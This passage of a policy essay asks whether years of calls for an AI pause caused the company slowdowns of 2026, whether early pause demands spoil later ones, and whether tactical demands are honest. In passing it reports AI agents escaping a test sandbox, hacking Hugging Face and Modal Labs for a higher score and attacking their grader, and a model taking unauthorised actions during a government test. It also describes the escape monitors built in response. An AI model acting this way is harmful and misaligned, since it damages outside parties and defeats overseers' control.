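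The two main parts of a scaling policy, tests for danger and a willingness to slow down, existed before the letter. The letter may have led companies to combine them sooner. A scaling policy was a convenient reply to people demanding a halt, because it let a company say when it would stop without having to stop yet.

### The turn towards opportunity

The most demanding promise on paper came from the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. PauseAI had held protests in several countries about a week earlier, too late to have shaped the text much, since governments and companies would have settled most of it by then.

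The political mood changed in 2025. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In July the White House published a plan that, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, encouraged innovation by removing regulations and supported efforts to evaluate models and understand how they work. That same year, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a rival did, and Google published a safety document weeks late.

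Calls for a halt became more frequent and more drastic in 2025. In September, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The protesters at DeepMind's London office asked its head, Demis Hassabis, to declare that the company would stop developing more advanced models if the other leading companies did. In October, the Future of Life Institute published its statement on superintelligence. If such calls were enough to make companies cautious, we would expect them to have been cautious in 2025.

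The hunger strikers got something close to the statement they wanted. An interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. Hassabis had favoured international cooperation for years, so the strike may only have made journalists more likely to ask him about a pause. His answer also required no action from him while his rivals carried on. But Reagan's offer to scrap medium-range missiles required no action at first either, and other company heads can hold Hassabis to a public answer. In March 2026, marchers in San Francisco took the strikers' demand to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

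### The summer of 2026

Much of the argument about causes depends on the order of events in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that an unreleased model has found and exploited long-hidden flaws in widely used software |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a worldwide means of slowing or pausing AI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
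| 28 July | Employees of the leading companies publish a statement on pacing |
| By 30 July | Altman says the attack forced OpenAI to pause training |
| About 1 September | Anthropic says it paused some training for several weeks |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress, and Altman and Musk agree |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House |
| 20 October | Campaigners hold a walkout to demand a freeze on AI |
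| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next model |

In June Anthropic called for the world to have a way to "slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic was the first leading company to ask explicitly for such a mechanism. At the same time, the company disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of its code, and it warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight.

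OpenAI's disclosure in July alarmed many more people. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a closed environment and reached the open internet. To get a higher score, they broke into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. More than 1,200 agents took part and divided up the work on a message board, according to 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！* (2026), a Chinese news report. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, thought the agents were pursuing a score and had no plan beyond that.

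A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatures by September. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research. This is a milder request than a slowdown, since the tools might never be used. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, signed it but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

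Both companies then disclosed that they had stopped some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic did so after two incidents of its own. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Anthropic found that the model kept assuming it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and stops the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar tool that blocks suspected attempts to escape a test. These changes address the particular failures and would make sense even if nobody had called for a pause.

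### Amodei's September essay and the accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He pointed out that the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

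His plan has three steps. First, every leading company would give outside evaluators the access that Anthropic promised in the same essay. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where such agreements might break the law. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

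Amodei wrote that the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He said the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that current models offer endless material for research and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Nora Belrose had argued against a pause on the grounds that researchers need real models to study, and Amodei used the same argument as a reason to slow down now.

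Other company heads replied within hours. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Altman also promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed too (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. It was unclear how far those who agreed would go (The Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*).

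The American government did not take up the idea of slowing down. On 29 September, Donald Trump and industry leaders announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page voluntary pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The companies also agreed to try to stop their systems from hacking others. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, thought it showed that companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

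The accord covers part of Amodei's first step and none of the coordinated slowing in his second. At the same event, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly. A few days later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported, although the White House had just agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Anyone who hoped the demand for a pause would produce milder rules could count the accord as a small success but, like the voluntary programmes discussed earlier, it may satisfy people who would otherwise have pressed for a law.

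### The delay of Anthropic's next model

The people who walked out on 20 October asked for far more, and no company froze anything in response. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January.

He said that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before starting, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait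 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model for research on more capable ones. Smaller-scale research would continue, and Amodei expected it to make up some of the delay, "but far from all".

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI could automate its own development, disagreed with him about how much of the delay would remain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in their model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The forecasters thought this estimate was slightly too low.

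The 14-day wait gains more time in the same model, though it may sound like a smaller concession, because it applies to every new generation of AI. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. The 60-day wait that Amodei wants governments to require would gain only about four months, well short of the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

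Amodei's case for the delay doesn't depend on its effect on the date of dangerous AI. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work wasn't good enough by January. A hundred people also do about twelve person-years of work in six weeks. If they fix a serious weakness in the next model's security, that could be worth more than a few days of calendar time. For someone who thinks a pause would be harmful, a short delay has the advantage that hardly any overhang builds up.

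The delay is of almost no use to someone who thinks the world needs a long pause. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the November essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

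### Did the incidents do it?

If incidents alone made companies slow down, we would expect companies that had an incident to slow down soon afterwards, the others to carry on, and nobody to show much interest in slowing down beforehand. The first two predictions fit the summer's pauses well. Staff at Google and Meta also signed the July statement, but by early September only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that they had stopped any training, and both had just had a model do something alarming. Altman said the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

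Companies in other industries have paused work after accidents without any long campaign for a halt. Uber suspended its tests of self-driving cars in March 2018, after one of them killed a woman in Arizona, and didn't return to public roads in self-driving mode until December. So OpenAI might well have paused for two weeks even if nobody had ever called for an AI pause.

Incidents explain the rest less well. Anthropic asked for a way to pause AI seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and Amodei said that no incident caused the November delay. His other stated cause, the speed at which AI was taking over AI research, is consistent with both the request and the delay. It was Anthropic's main argument in June, and METR reported in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year or so earlier. A company that sees this in its own data has a reason to be nervous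 regardless of what campaigners do.

Uber also didn't ask every car maker to slow down under international supervision. Companies often stop a project that has gone wrong, but they seldom ask governments to slow their whole industry. Of the things AI companies have done, the incidents explain this kind of request least, and years of calls for a pause are most likely to have influenced it.

### Did years of calls make slowing down thinkable?

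Campaigners would say that by 2026 the idea of a slowdown was already familiar, so frightened executives could propose one. If so, the executives' proposals should resemble the campaigners' earlier ones, and to some extent they do. The 2023 letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and Amodei wants outside evaluators to verify that companies keep their promises and governments to help the companies coordinate. Axios observed that a campaign once led by sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres now had company co-founders and chief scientists among its champions.

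John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. An executive who privately favours a slowdown may say nothing for fear of being alone, and a public demand shows him that others agree. The 2023 letter could have shown the same to people who were already worried. But Schulman was talking about a statement by insiders, and an executive learns less about what his rivals think from a letter by outsiders.

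The proposals could also be similar because both groups learned from the same sources. The people who wrote the letters and the people who founded the companies had read the same books and often knew one another, and Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016. OpenAI had already mentioned limiting the growth of computing power in February 2023, so at least one company didn't get the idea from the letter.

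In his September essay, Amodei mentions the 2023 letter only as an example of an idea whose time had not come. This could be a radical flank effect, in which the demand for a pause makes pacing look moderate and lets Amodei present himself as the reasonable one. But it is weak evidence of one, because people who simply disagree with a demand also mention it in order to reject it.

PauseAI has made more specific demands than anyone else, so its record should help answer the question. Holly Elmore claims that its strategy works at all doses, which implies that it has won a series of small victories. The best documented is the parliamentarians' letter of August 2025 about Google's late safety document. When Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, that November, it published the model's safety document the same day. Journalists and AI researchers had also complained about the earlier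 delay, so PauseAI can claim only part of the credit. The group has much less to show for its larger aims. No treaty like the one it proposed exists, and Amodei names neither PauseAI nor any other campaign among his reasons for slowing down.

### Did staff force their employers' hand?

Some people in the industry thought the summer's pauses were a direct result of the employees' statement. Nolan quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether this was a "success story" for the statement. The timing makes this less likely in OpenAI's case, because by 30 July, two days after the statement came out, Altman was already attributing the company's pause to the Hugging Face attack.

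The statement also doesn't look like staff putting pressure on their managers. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. If staff had been forcing reluctant managers to act, we would expect the managers to hesitate, bargain or refuse to sign.

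The statement may have had more influence on Amodei's September essay. When Anthropic disclosed its training pause, it mentioned that many of its employees and some of its leaders had signed the statement, and promised to say more within weeks about how it would contribute to coordinated pacing. The essay kept that promise. A few days before it appeared, an Anthropic researcher had resigned, accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives, and a senior colleague then put the chance that AI would cause a mass extinction within the decade at over 10 per cent. Amodei has said how much he thinks recruits influence AI companies, so he would have noticed his staff's concerns. This doesn't prove that he wrote the essay because of them, but it would have been awkward for Anthropic not to follow through after telling its employees it would say more.

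Staff could also have passed on pressure from campaigners. Some of the people who signed in 2026 may have gone into AI safety after reading about the 2023 letter. Finding out would require asking them, and it would be cheap to survey 1,386 people whose names are mostly public.

### Is it good for business?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offers the least flattering explanation, which is that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and it wanted the government to impose on its rivals the testing and auditing it already did. Karpf argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, that it would revise them if they got in its way, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public."

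Others had doubted Anthropic's motives since June. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who didn't think Anthropic's request for a pause mechanism was "a genuine call to slow down". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the request as part of a long effort to build a safety story that strengthens the company's market position.

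On this theory, a company should choose steps that do it little harm and announce them when they help it most. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and announced the delay eleven days later. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. The delay evidently didn't frighten investors, though newly listed shares move for many reasons and one day's rise proves little. A commenter on the forum LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake delay.

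Other evidence doesn't fit the theory well. Altman said that OpenAI would put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is a real sacrifice, although Basu reports that the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic's support for slowing down had made it unpopular with Trump's supporters. A leading company that wanted only to hold back its rivals would also have no reason to move more than 100 of its own researchers away from improving its models. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

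Fear of the government may also have been a commercial motive. Parekh recalls that in June American officials took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. After that, a company might well prefer an agreed system of pacing with known rules to the risk of another sudden ban. This would resemble the threat effect that Maxwell and colleagues modelled, except that the threat came from officials alarmed by what the models could do, and campaigners may have had nothing to do with it.

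The campaign could have had an effect even if the companies' motives were commercial, because slowing down is good advertising only if customers, recruits or voters want it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a mid-September poll in which 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI down. Campaigners may have helped to create that demand. But most Americans had already supported a six-month pause in 2023, and companies did very little to satisfy them in the years between.

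### What the order of events can show

The years from 2023 to 2025 are a rough test of what calls for a pause can do by themselves. There were letters, marches and hunger strikes, and no leading company stopped training a model because of them. We can't test what the incidents would have done by themselves, because that would take a 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and nobody had ever proposed a pause. The calls may have made companies readier to act when the incidents happened, or the incidents may have been enough without them. The order of events is equally consistent with both explanations.

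Historians of the nuclear freeze could judge the campaign's influence better because they had White House memos in which Reagan's staff discussed it. The equivalent here would be company emails from July to November 2026. The calls for a pause probably mattered if executives discussed the campaigners or worried about what a new Congress might impose in January, and probably didn't if they discussed only the attack, the state of their security and the share listing. Public essays are a poor substitute, since a chief executive has reasons to present a decision as his own and little reason to credit protesters.

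Asking whether the calls caused the slowdown can also mislead someone who wants to know whether the calls were worth making. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies had a 60 per cent chance of slowing down as they did without any calls for a pause and a 70 per cent chance with them, and that the calls never discouraged a company from slowing down. Then, given that companies did slow down after the calls, there is only a one in seven chance that the calls made the difference, and a historian should say that they probably didn't cause the slowdown. But somebody deciding in 2023 whether to sign the letter should have cared about the increase of ten percentage points, which is the same increase in the chance of safety gains that made the call worthwhile in the earlier example.

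## Does calling for a pause too early make a later, better one less likely?

Some people think a pause today would be bad only because it would come too soon. They expect to want one in a few years, when AI is more dangerous and researchers have stronger models to study. Before they sign a letter demanding a pause now, they have to consider how it might affect the chance of a later one.

The effect on a later pause can easily decide whether calling for an early one does more good than harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-timed later pause would do 20 units of good and an early one would do 2 units of harm. A letter that makes the early pause one percentage point more likely then does 0.02 units of expected harm. Raising the chance of the later pause by 0.1 percentage points would offset that harm, while lowering it by the same amount would double the harm. The early pause is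 much worse if it rules out a later one that would otherwise have had a 30 per cent chance of happening. Its harm then rises by 6 units to 8, and the letter has to make the later pause 0.4 percentage points more likely to offset the expected harm.

### The claim that society gets one chance

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his detailed forecasts of advanced AI, explained why he hadn't signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. He argued that AI will be most dangerous once it can automate AI research, because progress will then be extremely fast. At that point, he said, having six months for safety work instead of two could make an enormous difference, and politicians would be readier to act because they could see what AI could do. He therefore thought a pause would be "much more impactful later on", and that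 pausing early, especially voluntarily, might mean giving up the chance to pause then. People on AI safety forums often attribute a broader claim to him, that society may get only one chance at a pause.

Shulman's main reason had more to do with rivals than with the public's patience. A company or country that lets less cautious rivals catch up now can't stop later, when stopping matters most, without falling behind. He said he might feel differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported. In a later forum discussion, someone pointed out that if one country paused, its rival might relax, pause too, or slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman agreed this was possible but still expected the gap to narrow.

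Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described another way an early pause could go wrong. In *We're Not Ready*, he worried that a partial pause might end because people felt its advocates had "cried wolf", and that very fast progress might follow. PauseAI asks for a pause with no fixed end, which would make a second one unnecessary if it lasted, but governments may end it anyway.

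Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that there is a fixed stock of "pausing credit" to save up. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, written in mid-2026, she argued that pausing once would make it much easier to pause again, because governments would have built the machinery and the public would have seen that it could be done. One commenter wasn't sure the world is better prepared for a pandemic now than in 2020, given how many people came to resent Covid measures. Another replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while hardly anyone would notice a halt to AI research. A third put the odds that an early pause would help a later one at about 50-50.

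The answer probably depends largely on what people think the first pause achieved. In a separate forum discussion, one participant thought that pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful, and feared that people who had watched a pointless pause would be less willing to try another.

### What a refused demand costs

So far, all the harm comes from an early pause that actually happens. A letter that nobody obeys doesn't use up anybody's lead. *Explaining the Joke: Pausing is The Way*, an essay by a PauseAI member, lists four arguments that apply to the call as well. According to these arguments, which *Explaining the Joke* sets out in order to rebut them, an early call might

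- spend political capital that later campaigners will need;
- be wasted, because a long pause is unlikely before a "warning shot", an AI failure serious enough to change public opinion;
- make people who worry about AI look alarmist;
- bring in campaigners who aren't experts and who ask for a pause for the wrong reasons.

The second is a reason to expect an early call to achieve little, but not to expect it to do harm. The fourth repeats the worry about allies, which applies to a late campaign almost as much as to an early one. That leaves political capital and the fear of looking alarmist.

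Shulman made the argument about political capital himself, saying he would put an early pause "quite far down the list" of things to ask policymakers for. He agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that people worried about AI should look for policies that add a lot of safety without greatly annoying those who disagree. A six-month moratorium infuriates people who want AI's benefits soon, and in Shulman's view it adds little safety or even reduces it. He preferred alignment work and rules that let governments see what companies are training.

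The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger thinks it is a mistake to treat influence as something to save up. In *AI coordination needs clear wins* (2022), he cited research finding that American presidents who get one law through Congress can pass the next more easily. Somebody later quoted this passage in reply to Shulman, but left out Hubinger's warning that trying and failing has the opposite effect. Hubinger's theory therefore implies that an early call for a pause makes a later one more likely if governments agree to it, and less likely if they refuse. He recommended starting with small, clear wins, and PauseAI's complaint about Google's missing safety document fits that advice much better than a demand for a treaty.

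Refusals don't always do lasting damage, however. The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution, then passed a weakened one nine months later, with an election in between.

### Tornado warnings and the boy who cried wolf

American tornado warnings provide good data on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, because about three in four are false alarms. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 people in counties with a recent tornado warning what they had done. People were less likely to protect themselves in counties where more of the warnings had been false. Each extra percentage point in the false alarm rate reduced the odds that they acted by about 2 per cent, so the odds were about a third lower in a county where the rate was 20 points higher.

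But the people in the survey hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. About 65 per cent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and a county's real rate didn't predict what its residents thought the rate was. False alarms that people hadn't noticed seem unlikely to have reduced their trust, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about their result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) didn't find the same thing in *Cry Wolf Effect*. They ran four surveys in the south-eastern United States with 4,162 participants. About 87 per cent of the warnings in the participants' counties had been false, but participants guessed 39 per cent. Neither the real rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken protective action. When the researchers asked how a false alarm would affect them, 44 per cent said they would be more critical of future warnings, and 58 per cent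 said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions.

The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from death counts, which don't depend on people remembering how they responded to warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and estimated that similar tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. So false alarms probably do some harm, but many people still take shelter even though most warnings are false alarms.

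Legislators may be less forgiving of false alarms about AI. People in Alabama know that tornadoes are real because they see the damage every year, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Taking shelter also takes only a few minutes, while a pause would cost companies billions. But people can call for a pause without making a forecast that could fail. The 2023 letter argued that the risk was too high to accept and didn't predict a disaster by any date. Similarly, many of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed considered a false alarm justified if there had been good reason to issue the warning.

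Research on volcanoes supports the distinction. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* explains that people stop complying mainly when they take alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and that forecasters can keep their credibility by being open about uncertainty. A campaigner who said that the next model would kill everyone would therefore lose more credibility if it didn't than one who said that nobody could rule it out. Failing to warn can also damage trust more than warning too often. People later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, to have been justified even though the feared eruption never came, but the failure to warn people near Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia caused lasting criticism.

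### Why campaigners want to start now

Holly Elmore thinks trying to time the demand is a mistake. She argues that campaigners have to start asking now if they are to get a pause at any point, and that a pause will become more popular as people get used to the idea. She also thinks a warning shot will help mainly if people already believe that a pause would have prevented it.

Some of the delay is practical. One of Grace's commenters set out the likely steps towards an international pause: campaigners win over the public and policymakers, experts work out how to track chips, a first round of negotiations fails, a second succeeds, and the agreement takes effect two years later. *Explaining the Joke* adds that people need time to learn how to organise a protest, and that AI will be harder to restrain once more of the economy depends on it, as happened with fossil fuels.

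Governments can move much faster when they are frightened. American officials took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026 with little warning, though the order restricted the release of models, not their training. Another commenter thought the government could get about 80 per cent of the way to a pause by telling the large American companies to stop. An agreement with China would take much longer, but Shulman thinks a halt by American companies alone would waste their lead. The kind of pause he might support takes years to arrange, which is a good reason to start early.

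Advocates can start early without demanding an immediate halt. A reader of worldspiritsockpuppet, Grace's blog, expected the best time for a pause to be more than a year away but still thought it urgent to plan how to verify one.

### What governments do after a crisis

Elmore's point about warning shots fits what political scientists have found about crises. In the late 1970s, John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington about health and transport policy. He concluded that proposals often circulate for years until a crisis or an election opens a "policy window", which soon closes, so it benefits people who already have a proposal ready. Thomas Birkland later compared how Congress responded to different disasters. After earthquakes, organised scientists and engineers pressed for measures to reduce future damage. There was no comparable group for hurricanes,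 and the hearings that followed them dealt mostly with relief.

Proposals that have stalled in Congress for years can succeed in this way. Congress argued about liability for oil spills for roughly fifteen years before passing a law in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. But bad proposals can benefit too. About six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave officials surveillance powers they had wanted for years. If "pause now" is the most familiar answer to an AI disaster, a frightened government may adopt it without asking whether the treaty that would make it safe is ready.

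There is less evidence about AI. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues that well-publicised incidents have driven changes in AI policy, and its examples include the pushback against a discriminatory algorithm in Britain's visa system. It doesn't compare cases where someone had a proposal ready with cases where no one did. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to turn a warning shot into useful change as an open research question.

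A warning shot may achieve nothing by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build general AI in which a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally. If an accident convinces both that a catastrophe would do each of them 200 units of harm instead of 100, the advantage of being ahead stays the same, so neither slows down. If each thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the accident speeds up the race. The accident helps only if it leads governments to change what the racers stand to gain or lose, for example by making companies liable for the damage they cause. The model makes the extreme assumption that the winner takes nearly everything, but it gives another reason to draft rules in advance.

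Officials can do some of this work without a public campaign. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American government AI project prepare a plan for pausing in the face of imminent catastrophe, as detailed as the plans the country once kept for nuclear war. Someone who fears the effects of an early public demand for a pause could still support this planning. But officials may not write such a plan unless someone persuades them that they might need it.

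### Asking now for a pause later

Campaigners can also ask now for a law that imposes a conditional pause, which would start only if a dangerous model appeared. Most of the timing objection doesn't apply to this demand. Development continues until the condition is met, so the leading company keeps its lead and researchers get stronger models to study. If no dangerous model appears, campaigners won't have raised a false alarm, because asking for the law doesn't require predicting that one will. The proposal will also be ready when a crisis comes.

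The argument about political capital still partly holds. Legislators can refuse a conditional pause too, and companies fought even the milder SB 1047. But a politician who thinks today's models are harmless can vote for a conditional pause without changing their mind, since they should expect the pause never to begin.

A trigger that is too sensitive produces the early pause its supporters wanted to avoid, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the pause comes too late. People may also disagree about whether a company has met the trigger, as METR and Anthropic did over the warning threshold for Anthropic's July models. And a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment before it has to act on it, as Anthropic did with its conditional promise to pause. Withdrawing a law is harder, but it can be done. Shulman praised President Biden's order requiring companies to report on the training of powerful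 models because it kept a later pause possible, but President Trump revoked it.

Elmore objects instead that "Pause NOW" is the clearest message to rally people around. She also believes that AI is already too dangerous and that waiting for a trigger would only delay an overdue pause. People who want a later pause don't share that belief, but they still have to consider how much support a more complicated demand would lose. "Pause AI" is easier to chant than a capability threshold. But the protesters who marched in San Francisco in 2026 asked each company to promise to pause if the others did. Although that condition concerns rivals rather than danger, it shows that people will march for a conditional demand.

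### What happened after the 2023 letter

The years since the 2023 letter are a rough test of whether a refused demand for a pause does lasting damage, because the demand failed and no catastrophe followed. If it does, the slowdown proposals of 2026 should have been hard to raise. Amodei's complaint about a backlash is consistent with this, and so is his care in September to distinguish pacing from halting, since he would probably have used the word "pause" if he had thought it helpful.

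But Anthropic had used the word in its own request in June. One of the march organisers claimed that their March protest played an important part in prompting a statement OpenAI made at about the same time, but said the reasons had to stay private, so nobody else can check the claim. The public doesn't seem to have stopped listening either. A 2023 poll found that most Americans favoured a six-month pause, and a 2026 poll found that most favoured slowing AI down. The polls asked different questions, so comparing them can't reveal a small change in support, but if the public had learned to ignore the warnings, most people probably wouldn't have favoured a slowdown in 2026.

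The 2023 letter's demand for a pause was refused, but this didn't prevent serious proposals three years later, though they might have come sooner or met less resistance without the letter. This history is much weaker evidence on whether there is only one chance to pause, since no government has yet halted training and then had to decide whether to do it again. The closest example of a repeated pause is at Anthropic, which held back some of its training twice in 2026.

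## Is it honest to call for a pause you would not want?

Someone who wants a pause in a few years can ask for exactly that. But people who expect any pause to do harm might still join a call for one, hoping it will frighten companies into better safety work. They would be demanding something they hope nobody will grant. Even if the results were good, they might have deceived people.

Imagine four people who are all worried about AI. The sincere campaigner thinks a pause would be good and demands one. The tactical campaigner thinks a pause would be bad but demands one anyway, for the side effects of demanding it. The donor also thinks a pause would be bad and demands nothing, but gives money to sincere campaigners. The moderate asks for a related policy that they do want, such as mandatory testing.

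The sincere campaigner and the moderate both want what they ask for, so they aren't deceiving anyone, even if they are wrong about AI. The donor's position is less comfortable but still defensible. The donor could say publicly that a pause would do harm and that companies behave better when PauseAI is watching them. Unless PauseAI returned the money, most of the donation's effect would survive the announcement, because its members would want a pause as much as before and would know whose money they were spending. The donation becomes deceptive only if the donor lets the campaign present them as a supporter of a pause. The tactical campaigner can't make the same announcement without spoiling the plan.

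### What a demand tells people

A demand can't be a lie in the strict sense, because "Pause AI now" is neither true nor false. *A Lie Is a Lie* (Sherwood, 2021) defines lying as asserting something you believe to be false in order to deceive and disadvantage somebody. But the philosopher John Searle pointed out that anyone who makes a request expresses a wish for the hearer to do the thing, which is why it would be baffling to say "Please shut the window, though I don't want you to." People who speak on behalf of others are exceptions. A judge doesn't treat a barrister's plea for an acquittal as a report of the barrister's private hopes, but people who sign an open letter are speaking for themselves.

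Open letters also make plain assertions. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter said that developers should build powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive. Anyone who signed it while believing the opposite came much closer to lying.

A demand expresses a wish, not a forecast, so you can honestly ask for something you don't expect to get. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, reports that Musk told a conference that June he had never expected anyone to agree, but wanted to say for the record that there should be a pause. If he meant it, his signature was sincere. A demand is also sincere if the speaker wants it as worded, so someone who would welcome a well-run global pause but fears that governments would botch it can honestly ask for the well-run one, even if asking is unwise.

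In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Chrisman distinguishes expressive sincerity, roughly saying what you really think, from discursive integrity, roughly standing by what you have said. Musk, who called for a pause but soon started an AI company, may have had sincerity without integrity. A campaigner who calls for a pause as a tactic, without wanting one, has neither. If a government started drafting the pause, this person would have to lobby against their own demand or keep quiet while the government did the harm they expected.

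### Bluffing in business and in politics

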